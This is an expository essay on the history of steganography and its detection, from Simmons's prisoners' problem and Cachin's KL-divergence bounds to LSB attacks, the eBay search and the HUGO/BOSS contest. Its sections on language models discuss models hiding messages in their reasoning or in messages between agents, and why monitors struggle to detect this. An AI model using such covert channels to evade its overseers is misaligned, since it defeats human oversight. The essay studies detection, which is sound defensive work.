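# What the History of Detecting Hidden Messages in Images and Text Teaches About Monitoring AI Systems

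## The problem of detecting a hidden message

Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking object, such as a photograph or a letter, so that nobody suspects it is there. Steganalysis means detecting that an object carries a hidden message, whether or not anyone can read it. Both are old. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Ross Anderson retells how a message under the wax of a writing tablet warned the Greeks of Xerxes' intentions, and how Aeneas the Tactician dotted successive letters of an innocent text with secret ink. Academic study of steganography began in the 1980s. For more than 25 years, its researchers have split into those who design ways to hide messages in digital files and those who build detectors for them. The detector builders' successes and failures now also interest people who monitor what AI systems read, write and send to each other.

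### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described two prisoners, conventionally called Alice and Bob, who are held in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter before passing it on. If he finds anything in cipher, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Alice and Bob therefore have to plan the escape in letters that seem to be about something else.

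The story addressed a real problem in arms control. As Anderson explains, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify treaties. A sensor might report how many missiles a site held, but it must not reveal where they were, so each country had to work out what the other's equipment could secretly send in its reports. Simmons found a hiding place in the authentication code, the extra bits that prove a report is genuine. Simmons's later paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that a message with *r* bits of authentication can carry a smaller number of secret bits, which weakens the authentication by that number but leaves the open message unchanged. Under reasonable conditions, detecting even the existence of this channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

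In the prison example, an innocent letter is called a cover, and a letter with the escape plan hidden in it is a stego object. The plan itself is the payload, a word that also refers to its size in bits. Embedding is the procedure that puts the payload into the letter, and Bob reverses it to get the payload out. Alice and Bob also share a key, a secret they agreed on before their arrest, which determines where or how the payload is hidden. Anderson describes computer programs that do this with pictures. The brightness of each pixel is a number, and changing its last binary digit usually alters the picture too little for the warden to see. The program expands the key into a long random-looking sequence, uses the sequence to pick pixels, and writes the payload into their last digits. Bob uses the same key to find those pixels and read the payload.

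Encryption scrambles a message so that an interceptor cannot understand it, but it does not hide the scrambled text. The presence of that text can itself be incriminating, as in Anderson's example of enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government.

Watermarking is closer to steganography, since it also puts extra information into a picture or a text, but the existence of the mark is usually public. Christian Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000) separates watermarks, which put the same sign of origin into every copy, from fingerprints, which differ from copy to copy so that an owner can trace a leaked one to its buyer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone attacking a watermark tries to destroy or remove it without spoiling the picture, whereas the warden wants to know whether the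 letter contains a hidden message. A fingerprint can also be steganography for someone who doesn't know it is there. Anderson repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, when British Prime Minister, became so irritated by leaks of cabinet papers that she had ministers' word processors programmed to encode their identity in the spacing between words.

The warden succeeds as soon as he has good grounds to believe that a letter contains an escape plan, even if he can't read the plan. Steganalysis uses the same standard of success. This standard helps the warden because a careful sender encrypts the message before embedding it, so reading it would also require breaking a cipher. But it makes an accusation harder to defend, since he can only claim that a hidden plan is probable and can't show it to anyone.

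So far the warden only watches, which makes him a passive warden. An active warden alters the messages he passes on. In Anderson's account, a wartime censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

### What the warden knows

Any claim that a hiding method is safe depends on what the opponent knows about it. Under a rule named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, cryptographers assume that the opponent knows the method in full and lacks only the key. Anderson and Cachin both apply this rule to steganography, where the opponent is the warden. The reasons are practical, since software leaks, people talk, and nobody can quantify the safety of a method that works only while it stays obscure.

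Kerckhoffs's principle lets the warden run the embedding program himself, on his own covers and with his own keys, and study what changes. *On Comparing Ad Hoc Detectors with Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2023) points out that machine learning can produce a detector from many examples of covers and stego objects, without any knowledge of how the embedding works inside. The principle rightly makes the test severe for hiding methods, but it also makes the test lenient for detectors, because somebody watching real traffic may not know which method is in use, if any. An error rate measured against a known method is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

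### Measuring how well a payload is hidden

In 1998 Cachin turned the warden's task into a problem in statistics. Covers come from one probability distribution, $P_C$, and stego objects from another, $P_S$. The warden sees a single object and has to decide which of the two produced it. How well he can possibly do depends on how far apart the distributions lie, and Cachin measured that with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

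$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible object $x$. Each term compares the probability of $x$ as a cover with its probability as a stego object, and weights the comparison by how often $x$ occurs among covers. The total is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. In that case Cachin calls the system perfectly secure, and examining the letter doesn't help the warden decide whether it hides a message. If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, the system is "$\varepsilon$-secure".

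For example, suppose covers are strings of independent bits, each with a 60 percent chance of being a one, and embedding replaces those bits with an encrypted payload in which zeros and ones are equally likely. The divergence for each bit is $0.6\log_2(0.6/0.5)+0.4\log_2(0.4/0.5)$, or about 0.029.

The number matters because it limits every detector, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. Write $\alpha$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of covers that a detector wrongly labels as stego, and $\beta$ for the missed-detection rate, the share of stego objects that it wrongly labels as cover. Processing an object down to a yes or a no cannot increase the divergence, and from this Cachin derives

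$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;D(P_C\,\|\,P_S).$$

If the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, then $\alpha=0$ and the inequality becomes $\beta\ge 2^{-D}$. With a divergence of 0.01, he misses at least 99.3 percent of the letters that carry a payload. If he accepts false alarms on 5 percent of innocent letters, at the same divergence he can catch at most about 8 percent of the letters with a payload, hardly more than the 5 percent he would catch by flagging letters at random at that rate.

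Detection gets easier as the warden sees more data, because the divergences of independent objects add up. A hundred bits in the example above have a divergence of 2.9, which raises the upper limit on the detection rate of a warden who raises no false alarms from 2 percent to 87 percent. Cachin also uses Stein's lemma, a standard theorem, to show that over long runs of independent messages, the best achievable missed-detection rate for a fixed limit on false alarms falls exponentially with the number of messages.

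Cachin was careful not to claim too much for this definition. Perfect encryption turns a message into uniformly random bits, so if covers are also random bits, an encrypted message is perfectly hidden under the definition. But a warden would not let prisoners send each other pages of random bits. The result depends on an accurate description of normal letters, and nobody can write down $P_C$ for photographs or human correspondence. Anderson had seen the same difficulty from the prisoners' side. The warden needs a model of ordinary covers to detect hidden messages, and Alice and Bob are in danger if his model is better than theirs.

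In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's *Provably Secure Steganography* replaced Cachin's warden, who has unlimited computing power, with one whose computing time is limited. It called a system secure if the warden's advantage over guessing is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key grows longer. The two distributions may then differ, as long as finding the difference takes more computation than the warden can do. The paper proved that such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

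### Two kinds of error

These definitions describe how well the best possible detector could perform. An actual detector has to be tested, and the way people report the results can be very misleading.

Such a detector usually gives each object a score, as Dworetzky and colleagues describe, and its user sets a threshold above which objects are classified as stego and below which they are classified as cover. Lowering the threshold catches more stego objects but also wrongly flags more covers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of stego objects caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a perfect detector's curve passes through the corner where every stego object is caught and there are no false alarms.

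A ROC curve is hard to fit in a results table, so researchers reduce it to one number, often the area under the curve or the average error when half of the test objects are stego. Andreas Westfeld's *ROC Curves for Steganalysts* uses a simulation to show how much information this can lose. Westfeld compared two imaginary detectors, both tuned to catch half of the stego objects at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. One detector's scores follow a bell curve. The other's cluster more tightly, except for a few that are extremely high or low (a heavy-tailed distribution). He drew scores for 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego objects, repeated this 100,000 times for each detector, and took the median results.

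| Measure | Bell-curve scores | Heavy-tailed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (twice the area under the curve, minus one) | 0.755 | 0.805 |
| Error rate at the threshold where both error rates are equal | 20.5% | 9.8% |
| Stego objects caught at 1% false alarms | 25.5% | 1.3% |

The heavy-tailed detector can be more accurate than its rival and still be nearly useless at a 1 percent false alarm rate. On an even mix of covers and stego objects, it can be right about 90 percent of the time and its rival about 80 percent, with each threshold set to balance false alarms and misses. But keeping false alarms to 1 percent requires a threshold above the scores of all but the most extreme covers, and hardly any stego objects score that high.

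In practice, a detector has to work at the left-hand end of the curve, where false alarms are few, because most traffic is innocent and even a small false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real finds. Cachin remarks that outside rules may forbid the warden from making any false accusations. Bas and Butora reverse the usual practice in their detector for one class of JPEG photographs. They first fix the false-alarm rate, at a very small value if necessary, and then detect as many hidden messages as they can. They argue that an investigator needs to know that rate accurately before deciding anything.

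A detector's error rates are hard to know. Dworetzky and colleagues distinguish detectors derived from a statistical model of images, whose error rates are guaranteed as long as the model holds, from detectors that learn from examples. The models are often too simple for real pictures. Learned detectors are often far more accurate, but their builders can't control the error rates on images from sources outside the training set. Even within the training source, the false-alarm rates of the two kinds aren't directly comparable. A statistical test can hold the rate constant for every scene, whereas a learned detector applies one threshold to everything, so its published rate is an average over many scenes. A photographer who favors unusual subjects could therefore set off false alarms at a much higher rate than the published one.

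### Text from a language model

Language models add something that photographs never offered, a cover source that comes with its own probabilities. A model of this kind writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in the text so far, meaning the user's prompt and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

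$$p_i=\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

If a language model had a vocabulary of three words and scored "late" 2, "full" 1 and "empty" 0 as the next word after "The train was", their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The computer draws one word at random in these proportions, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different plausible continuations. A sender can hide a payload in the text by using secret bits instead of chance to choose the words. Yan and colleagues observe that most methods for hiding messages in generated text use only these probabilities from the model.

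Anyone who has both the model and the prompt therefore no longer has to guess $P_C$. But *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that Cachin's definition is poorly suited to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Describing innocent reasoning would require collecting innocent examples, and nobody yet knows how to separate those from the rest. A monitor also cannot safely use a description based on another model, because normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training procedures.

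The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If a person tampers with the random draw that selects each word, the model's probabilities still describe text without a hidden message, and the tampered text may or may not depart from them. If the model itself has learned to hide content in its writing, its probabilities already reflect the hiding, and the monitor has no clean version to compare them with.

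Where to look for a hidden message depends on who sends it. An AI system could carry one in its inputs, in its outputs, or in messages between agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence). With inputs, the sender is an outsider and the model is the receiver. The hidden message may sit in a web page, a document or an image, and it can be quite crude. Yan and colleagues list zero-width characters, and letters that look the same on the screen but have different codes, so a person sees ordinary text where a computer reads something else.

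When the monitored text is a model's output, the model takes Alice's place as the sender. Bob may be a person, another program, or the same model a few lines later, reading something it left in its own reasoning. Messages between agents come closest to the original prison scenario, with models as both prisoners and, in the version that Anwar and colleagues use, an auditor as the warden.

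## The first image detectors and the search of the web

Many early hiding programs worked as Anderson described, by writing the payload into the last binary digit, or least significant bit (LSB), of a picture's pixel values. This is called LSB replacement. Its proponents assumed that these bits were random noise in a photograph, so replacing them with an encrypted payload would make no difference. In 1999, Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published a chi-square test that showed this assumption was wrong.

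### How LSB replacement evens out a picture

Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255. Replacing the last bit of 100 or 101 can only give 100 or 101. The values therefore form fixed pairs (100 and 101, 102 and 103, and so on), and embedding never moves a pixel out of its pair. An encrypted payload has about as many ones as zeros, so about half the pixels the program uses already have the right last bit, and the program changes the other half.

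Suppose a photograph has 900 pixels with the value 100 and 500 with the value 101. A program that hides a message in half of the pixels changes about a quarter of all the pixels. About 225 go from 100 to 101 and about 125 go from 101 to 100, which leaves about 800 and 600. If the program uses every pixel, about 450 go up and 250 go down, and both values end with about 700. The counts in all the other pairs of values also become nearly equal, which rarely happens in ordinary photographs.

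The warden doesn't have the original photograph, but for this test he doesn't need it. Embedding leaves the total of each pair unchanged, here at 1,400, so half the total is the count that full embedding would produce. With $n_{2i}$ for the number of pixels at the even value of a pair and $n_{2i+1}$ for the number at the odd value, the test computes

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(n_{2i}-y_i^*)^2}{y_i^*},\qquad y_i^*=\frac{n_{2i}+n_{2i+1}}{2}.$$

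| Share of pixels used | Pixels at 100 | Pixels at 101 | This pair's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 500 | 57.1 |
| Half | 800 | 600 | 14.3 |
| All | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The counts vary by chance, so a fully used pair contributes about 0.5 to the total on average. A small total is therefore suspicious. The test converts the total into the probability that a fully used picture would show differences at least that large by chance. This probability is close to one for a fully used picture and close to zero for most covers. It isn't the probability that the picture hides a message, because it doesn't depend on how rare pictures with hidden messages are.

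The test works best when the warden knows where to look. Scattering the payload over half of the pixels leaves a contribution of 14.3, still far from 0.5, so the test misses it. But some programs fill the pixels in order from the top, so the same payload completely evens out the top half of the picture. The warden can test the first few percent of the picture, then larger and larger parts. The probability stays high until he reaches the end of the payload and then drops, so he also learns roughly how long the payload is. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, judged the test very reliable for payloads in a known place, but wrote that it detects scattered ones only when the payload has about as many bits as the picture has pixels.

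### Measuring a scattered payload

Their own method, RS analysis, closed much of that gap. The chi-square test only counts pixel values, without using their positions, while RS analysis compares each pixel with its neighbors.

Four neighboring pixels with the values 100, 100, 101 and 101 have a roughness of 1, which is the sum of the differences between neighbors. Swapping each of the middle two for its partner, as embedding might, changes the group to 100, 101, 100, 101 and raises its roughness to 3. A group that gets rougher under this swap is "regular", and one that gets smoother is "singular" (hence RS). Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so a small disturbance usually makes a group rougher, and regular groups outnumber singular ones.

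The warden then repeats the count with the pairs shifted by one, so that 99 goes with 100 and 101 with 102. This hardly changes the result for an ordinary photograph, because even values are no more likely than odd ones in a photographed scene. After embedding, the two counts differ, because embedding only swaps values within the original pairs. Suppose embedding has turned the smooth group above into 100, 101, 100, 101. Swapping the middle two values within the original pairs gives 100, 100, 101, 101, which is smoother, so the group now counts as singular. Swapping them within the shifted pairs gives 100, 102, 99, 101, which is even rougher, so the group counts as regular. Across a whole picture, embedding narrows the gap between the numbers of regular and singular groups under the original pairs and widens it under the shifted pairs.

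From the size of this effect the warden can estimate $p$, the share of pixels that carry payload bits. About $p/2$ of the pixels have changed. He counts the groups in the picture as he received it, then flips every last bit and counts again. Let $d_0$ be the share of regular groups minus the share of singular groups in the received picture, and $d_1$ the same difference after the flip, both with the original pairs. Let $d_{-0}$ and $d_{-1}$ be the corresponding differences with the shifted pairs. Fridrich and colleagues found that as more pixels change, the counts for the shifted pairs follow nearly straight lines and those for the original pairs follow parabolas. Tracing the curves back to the point where they meet, which is the picture before embedding, gives

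$$2(d_1+d_0)x^2+(d_{-0}-d_{-1}-d_1-3d_0)\,x+d_0-d_{-0}=0,\qquad p=\frac{x}{x-\tfrac12},$$

where $x$ is the root closer to zero. If the picture is clean, $d_0$ equals $d_{-0}$, so $x$ and $p$ are both zero. The shapes of the curves came from experiments, and the paper left a theoretical explanation for later.

On one photograph from a digital camera, with payloads from nothing to full capacity, the estimated share of changed pixels was almost always within one percentage point of the truth. Estimates were also small for pictures with no payload, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of the pixels over 331 clean grayscale photographs. The method was less accurate on one scanned color photograph. The estimate was about 2.5 percent before anyone had hidden anything in it, and when three commercial programs had changed about 10 percent of its pixels, the estimates ranged from 10.3 to 13.8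 percent.

Fridrich and colleagues put the limit of detection at 0.005 bits per pixel for good scans and camera images, or about 600 characters of text in a picture of a million pixels. Readings for clean pictures ordinarily vary by at least that much, so the method can't tell a picture with such a short message from a clean one.

RS analysis also depends on the fixed pairs of values particular to LSB replacement. A similar method, LSB matching, moves a value up or down by one at random, so the value can move outside its pair. LSB matching changes the picture by about the same amount, but Ker's *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* reports that it proved much harder to detect.

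### F5 and the cropped copy

Most photographs on the web are JPEG files. The format divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and stores each block as 64 numbers, called coefficients, which describe how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in it and are rounded to save space. JSteg, the first publicly available hiding program for JPEG files, replaced the last bits of the coefficients in order. The chi-square test works on coefficient counts just as it does on pixel counts.

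Westfeld had helped invent the test and knew its weaknesses, and in 2001 he published F5, a program that evaded it. F5 uses a key to scatter its changes. When it changes a coefficient, it moves the value one step toward zero, so a 3 becomes a 2 and a 1 becomes a 0. Values no longer swap within closed pairs, so the total for each pair is not constant and the chi-square test has no expected count to use for comparison. F5 also needs few changes. For short payloads, one of its settings stores three bits in a group of seven coefficients by changing at most one of them. In one case out of eight, the group already encodes the right bits and needs no change, so each change carries 3.43 bits on average.

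But F5's steps toward zero leave a picture with too many zeros and too few ones. To detect this, the warden needs the counts from the original picture, and *Steganalysis of JPEG Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea, 2003) gives a way to estimate them. The warden turns the suspect file back into pixels, cuts four pixels off each side, and compresses the result again with the same settings. The picture looks the same, but the grid of blocks now falls in different places, so the new coefficients mostly lose the effects of the embedding and their counts come close to those of the original.

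Suppose the cropped copy has 10,000 coefficients equal to zero, 4,000 of size one and 2,000 of size two, while the suspect picture has 10,400 zeros and 3,800 ones. If F5 changed a share $\beta$ of the coefficients, it turned $4{,}000\beta$ ones into zeros and $2{,}000\beta$ twos into ones. A $\beta$ of 10 percent fits both counts. A clean picture would give a $\beta$ near zero.

This broke F5, although the original evaluation used only 20 images. Many photographs are already JPEG files before F5 compresses them again, and double compression also shifts the counts. Fridrich and colleagues proposed a correction that estimated the quality setting of the first compression. An independent implementation with this correction was tested on 500 images without hidden messages and 500 with them. It still had a fairly high false-alarm rate for the share of hidden messages it caught.

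OutGuess, another JPEG program, had a similar history. Its author, Niels Provos, released version 0.2 in February 2001. This version used spare coefficients to restore the frequency counts that embedding had disturbed, and Provos stated in his release notes, *outguess and stegdetect downloads*, that no known test based on those counts could detect it. Fridrich's group then measured the small jumps in brightness at the edges of the blocks instead. On 70 images, 24 of them with payloads, they estimated the payload's length with a typical error of about six percentage points. Each program had been safe against the test its designer had in mind. Later designers tried to disturb fewer statistics, partly through adaptive embedding, which places the changes where a picture is hardest to model.

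Someone monitoring AI messages will rarely have a clean original either. As in the attack on F5, they might be able to alter the suspect message slightly and use the result as a stand-in for the original.

### Searching eBay

In February 2001 *USA Today* reported that terrorists were hiding messages in images on the web, and *Wired News* mentioned the auction sites eBay and Amazon. The reports gave no technical details that a reader could check. Provos and his colleague Peter Honeyman, at the University of Michigan, decided to search for such images themselves. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) describes the two programs they wrote, one to download JPEG images linked to eBay auctions and another, Stegdetect, to test them. They left out files smaller than 20 kilobytes, which had little room for a hidden message, and files larger than 400 kilobytes.

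Stegdetect looked for traces of three freely available programs: JSteg, JPHide and an older version of OutGuess. It ran a form of the chi-square test suited to the order in which each program changes coefficients. JSteg starts at the beginning of the picture, and JPHide follows a fixed table. OutGuess picks places at random, so Stegdetect moved a window across the picture and looked for stretches that seemed evened out.

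Provos and Honeyman first tried Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from a single digital camera. It raised no false alarms but missed many images that contained hidden messages. They then ran it on more than two million images from eBay, and later on a million from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups.

| Hiding program | Stego objects missed, camera photographs | eBay images flagged | Usenet images flagged |
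|---|---|---|---|
| JSteg | 2% | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| JPHide | 15–60% | 1% | 2.1% |
| OutGuess (older version) | 60% | 0.1% | 0.14% |

In all, Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 eBay images. LinuxSecurity's *scanning usenet for steganography* gives a figure of about 20,000 for Usenet.

Provos and Honeyman did not believe that eBay sellers had hidden thousands of messages. Stegdetect had trouble with some kinds of picture, including drawings and paintings with large areas of a single color. Many web images were also much lower in quality than the camera photographs. Bad luck in the calibration can't explain the difference. If the false-alarm rate on camera photographs had been 1 percent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,500 would have been less than one in a million. The web images were a different kind of cover from the camera photographs, and researchers now call this problem cover-source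 mismatch.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have left a serious problem. Suppose that one image in 100,000 carries a payload, that the detector catches every one of them, and that it wrongly flags 1 percent of covers. Two million images then contain 20 stego objects, and the detector finds all 20. It also flags about 20,000 innocent pictures. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged image really is a stego object, with $A$ for an alarm, $S$ for stego and $C$ for cover:

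$$P(S\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(A\mid S)\,P(S)+P(A\mid C)\,P(C)}=\frac{1\times 0.00001}{1\times 0.00001+0.01\times 0.99999}\approx 0.001$$

About one alarm in a thousand is real. Ignoring how rare the real cases are is called the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson had already described its effect on systems that detect intruders in computer networks. The detector in the example already catches every stego object, so only reducing false alarms can raise the proportion of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one cover in 100,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector meets that limit would require running it on about 300,000 covers without a false alarm. The 1,500 camera photographs could show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 0.2 percent, and only for that camera.

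For this reason, Provos and Honeyman preferred missing more hidden messages to raising more false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a rival claim about eBay. *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall* (Wayner, 2002) reproduces a mailing-list message about another investigator, Chet Hosmer. Hosmer reportedly found about one picture in 100,000 suspicious, but believed that only one file in 15 to 20 million held a hidden message. By those figures, fewer than one in a hundred of the suspicious pictures held one. The writer of the message compared Hosmer's figures with an earlier figure of 0.6 percent and complained that nobody had published an example.

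### Guessing the passwords

Flagged images needed a second test, and Provos and Honeyman based theirs on the passwords that users give the hiding programs. Another of their tools, Stegbreak, tried to extract a message from each flagged image using every entry in a large dictionary as the password. The dictionary had about 850,000 words from several languages for the eBay images, and 1.8 million words and short phrases for the Usenet images.

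Stegbreak also had to check whether a guessed password was correct. One version of JPHide encrypts a few of the picture's own coefficients with the password and stores 40 bits of the result in the file, so Stegbreak could repeat the calculation and compare. A wrong password matches by accident about once in a trillion tries. Testing 850,000 words on each of the 15,000 eBay images flagged for JPHide takes about 13 billion tries, so even one match would have been strong evidence of a real message. The older OutGuess stores much less data for checking a guess. With a large dictionary, Stegbreak found passwords that seemed to work for every image, so a match was not evidence of a hidden message.

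The work was too slow for one computer, so Provos and Honeyman divided it among about 60 machines at the university, and 230 for the Usenet images. They also included test images with known passwords, and Stegbreak found those passwords. It found no genuine hidden messages on eBay or Usenet.

### What finding nothing can show

Provos and Honeyman considered three explanations for the eBay result: hardly anyone was using steganography on the internet, people were using programs that Stegdetect couldn't detect, or everyone had chosen a strong password. They thought the first was most likely. They argued that some users always choose weak passwords, citing a study in which nearly 25 percent of passwords could be guessed, and that some would surely have used the popular programs that Stegdetect could detect.

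If Stegdetect missed 60 percent of JPHide messages, the worst figure for that program, and a quarter of JPHide's users chose guessable passwords, the search would have confirmed roughly one JPHide message in ten. If 30 unconnected people had each hidden one such message among the eBay images, the chance of confirming none would have been about 4 percent. The search is therefore fairly good evidence that there were not many more than 30 such messages, or about one in 70,000 images. But this assumes that Stegdetect caught as large a share on eBay as it did on the camera photographs, and that the senders chose their passwords independently. A single organized group with a strong password, the kind of sender the newspapers had been describing, could have posted hundreds of messages without the search confirming any of them.

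The search also couldn't cover OutGuess 0.2 and would have missed very short payloads. In later tests, Stegdetect missed nearly all JSteg messages under 50 bytes. The test images with known passwords checked only the password search, not the detector that chose which images to search. After searching Usenet, Provos and Honeyman concluded that either steganography was not in widespread use on the internet or they were looking in the wrong place. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that casual use of a few well-known programs was rare in the places they searched. It provides little information about careful senders. Because they judged each image separately, they also couldn't combine weak signs from many images by the same person.

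Anyone screening large numbers of AI messages should expect most alarms to be false unless hidden messages are common, and needs an independent way to check the alarms. If the screening finds nothing, that result is worth reporting only with the kinds and sizes of payload the screening could have caught.

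## The HUGO algorithm and the BOSS contest

F5 and OutGuess protected the statistics their designers had thought of, and Fridrich's group broke both by measuring something else. Pevný, Filler and Bas (2010) tried to avoid the same failure by protecting more than ten million statistics at once. *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* introduced HUGO, their algorithm for hiding payloads in the pixels of a picture. They then published the algorithm and challenged other researchers to detect its use.

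### Putting a price on each pixel

LSB replacement and LSB matching treat all pixels alike, although changes to some pixels are much harder to detect than changes to others. In a clear sky, a pixel's neighbors predict its brightness almost exactly, so a change of one level stands out statistically. In gravel or foliage, neighboring pixels may differ by 20 or 30 levels, and the same change is very hard to find. Adaptive embedding exploits this difference by giving every pixel $i$ a cost $\rho_i$, meant to measure how much a change there would help a detector. It then looks for the set of changes that carries the payload at the lowest total cost.

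Suppose Alice changes pixel $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Her expected total cost is the sum of all the products $\pi_i\rho_i$. The most she can send is the sum of the pixels' entropies:

$$m=\sum_i h(\pi_i),\qquad h(\pi)=-\pi\log_2\pi-(1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$$

A pixel that never changes contributes nothing to the payload, and one that changes half the time contributes a full bit. Minimizing the expected cost for a fixed payload $m$ gives

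$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}{1+e^{-\lambda\rho_i}}.$$

The odds of a change therefore fall exponentially with its cost. The scale factor $\lambda$ is the same for every pixel, and Alice adjusts it until the entropies add up to the length of her payload. A longer payload needs a smaller $\lambda$, which puts a larger share of the changes in high-cost pixels.

With a scale factor of 1, a pixel whose change adds 0.1 to the total distortion has a probability of about 0.475 of being changed and carries 0.998 bits. A pixel whose change adds 5 has a probability of about 0.007 and carries 0.058 bits. If 36 percent of a picture's pixels are low-distortion pixels of the first kind and the rest are high-distortion pixels of the second, the picture holds about 0.4 bits per pixel, and embedding changes about 18 percent of its pixels, nearly all of them low-distortion. An equally efficient method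 that ignored distortion would change only 8 percent of the pixels for the same payload, but most of those would be high-distortion pixels, and the total distortion would be more than six times as high. Adaptive embedding can therefore make more changes than a cruder method and still be harder to detect, provided the distortion values are right.

Bob doesn't have the original picture, so he can't calculate exactly how much distortion each change would cause or tell which pixels Alice changed. A simple code shows why he doesn't need to. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a payload bit is zero if the last bits of three pixels have an even sum, and one if the sum is odd. If the sum is already right, Alice does nothing. Otherwise she changes whichever of the three pixels she can change with the least distortion. Bob reads the payload bit by adding up the three last bits.

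Syndrome-trellis codes, which Tomáš Filler, Jan Judas and Jessica Fridrich developed, extend this idea to a whole picture. Each payload bit is again the sum of a set of last bits, but the sets overlap, so a single change can correct several payload bits. The encoder works through the picture pixel by pixel. When different sets of changes lead to the same partial result, it keeps only the set with the least total distortion. Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, call these codes a standard tool. They write that practical codes come so close to the theoretical minimum distortion that the designer's only real remaining task is to choose how much distortion to assign to each change.

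### HUGO's ten million counts

HUGO used the detectors' own measurements to estimate how detectable each pixel change would be. SPAM, one of the leading sets of detection statistics at the time, was based on differences between neighboring pixels. For example, a row of pixels with the values 100, 102, 101 and 101 has the differences 2, −1 and 0. SPAM measures how often each difference follows the two before it, using only differences from −3 to 3. Three consecutive differences with seven possible values each make 343 combinations. SPAM has one set of 343 numbers for rows and columns and another for diagonals, for a total of 686.

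HUGO counts the same kind of triples, but with differences from −90 to 90. That makes $2\times181^3$, or almost 12 million, counts. The cost of changing a pixel depends on how far the change would shift these counts, and each count has a weight:

$$w(d_1,d_2,d_3)=\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+d_3^2}+s\right)^{g}}$$

Here $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the three differences, and $s$ and $g$ are positive constants. If $s$ and $g$ are both 1, the triple (0, 0, 0), typical of a smooth area, has a weight of 1, and the triple (10, −20, 20) has a weight of 1/31. Flat triples are common, so a detector can learn their normal frequency precisely and pick up small changes in it. Any particular rough triple is rare, and its count varies a lot from one photograph to the next.

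After the code determines which pixels must change, HUGO can raise or lower the value of each one. It chooses the direction that disturbs the counts less, given the changes it has already made.

A detector of that time could not have used 12 million counts, because it would have had to learn from examples how much each one matters, and researchers had only thousands of pictures. HUGO just compares the counts before and after a change, with no need to learn from examples, so a larger model adds little except computing time. On a standard set of photographs, Pevný and colleagues found that HUGO could hide messages seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security. But they could measure security only with the detectors that existed then, and HUGO's model extended the statistics those detectors used.

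### Four months to break it

The contest, called BOSS for "Break Our Steganographic System", ran from September 9, 2010, to January 10, 2011. Participants received the algorithm and 9,074 training photographs, so they could make as many stego objects as they liked. They also received 1,000 test pictures and had to identify which ones carried a payload; 482 did. Every payload was 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 13,000 characters of text in a 512-by-512 grayscale picture, and participants knew this size in advance.

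These conditions strongly favored the detectors. The payload was 80 times the detection limit that Fridrich's group had given for RS analysis of LSB replacement. Even so, the best entry classified only 80.3 percent of the test pictures correctly. The next two reached 76.8 and 67 percent. A participant who called every picture a cover would have scored 51.8 percent.

Jessica Fridrich, Jan Kodovský, Vojtěch Holub and Miroslav Goljan of Binghamton University won, and Gul and Kurugollu came second, with 35 fewer pictures classified correctly. On a test set of this size, two equally good detectors with independent errors would differ by that much or more about once in 18 contests, so the winning detector was probably better than the runner-up, but not certainly.

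HUGO was clearly detectable at this payload. But the detectors had error rates of about 20 percent or more, so nearly every alarm in a search like the one on eBay would have been false.

### The missing camera

The organizers made the contest harder than they intended because 153 of the 1,000 test pictures came from a camera that had supplied no training pictures. The winning detector wrongly flagged almost 47 percent of that camera's covers as stego. If about half of the 153 pictures were covers, these false alarms account for more than 35 of the winners' 197 mistakes.

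This was another case of cover-source mismatch. The setting was milder than in the eBay search because the same organizers had prepared both sets of pictures in the same format, but a change of camera was still enough to cause a mismatch. Cameras differ in their sensors and in how they process a photograph, and both affect the fine noise that a detector measures, so the ordinary noise of an unfamiliar camera can look like embedding.

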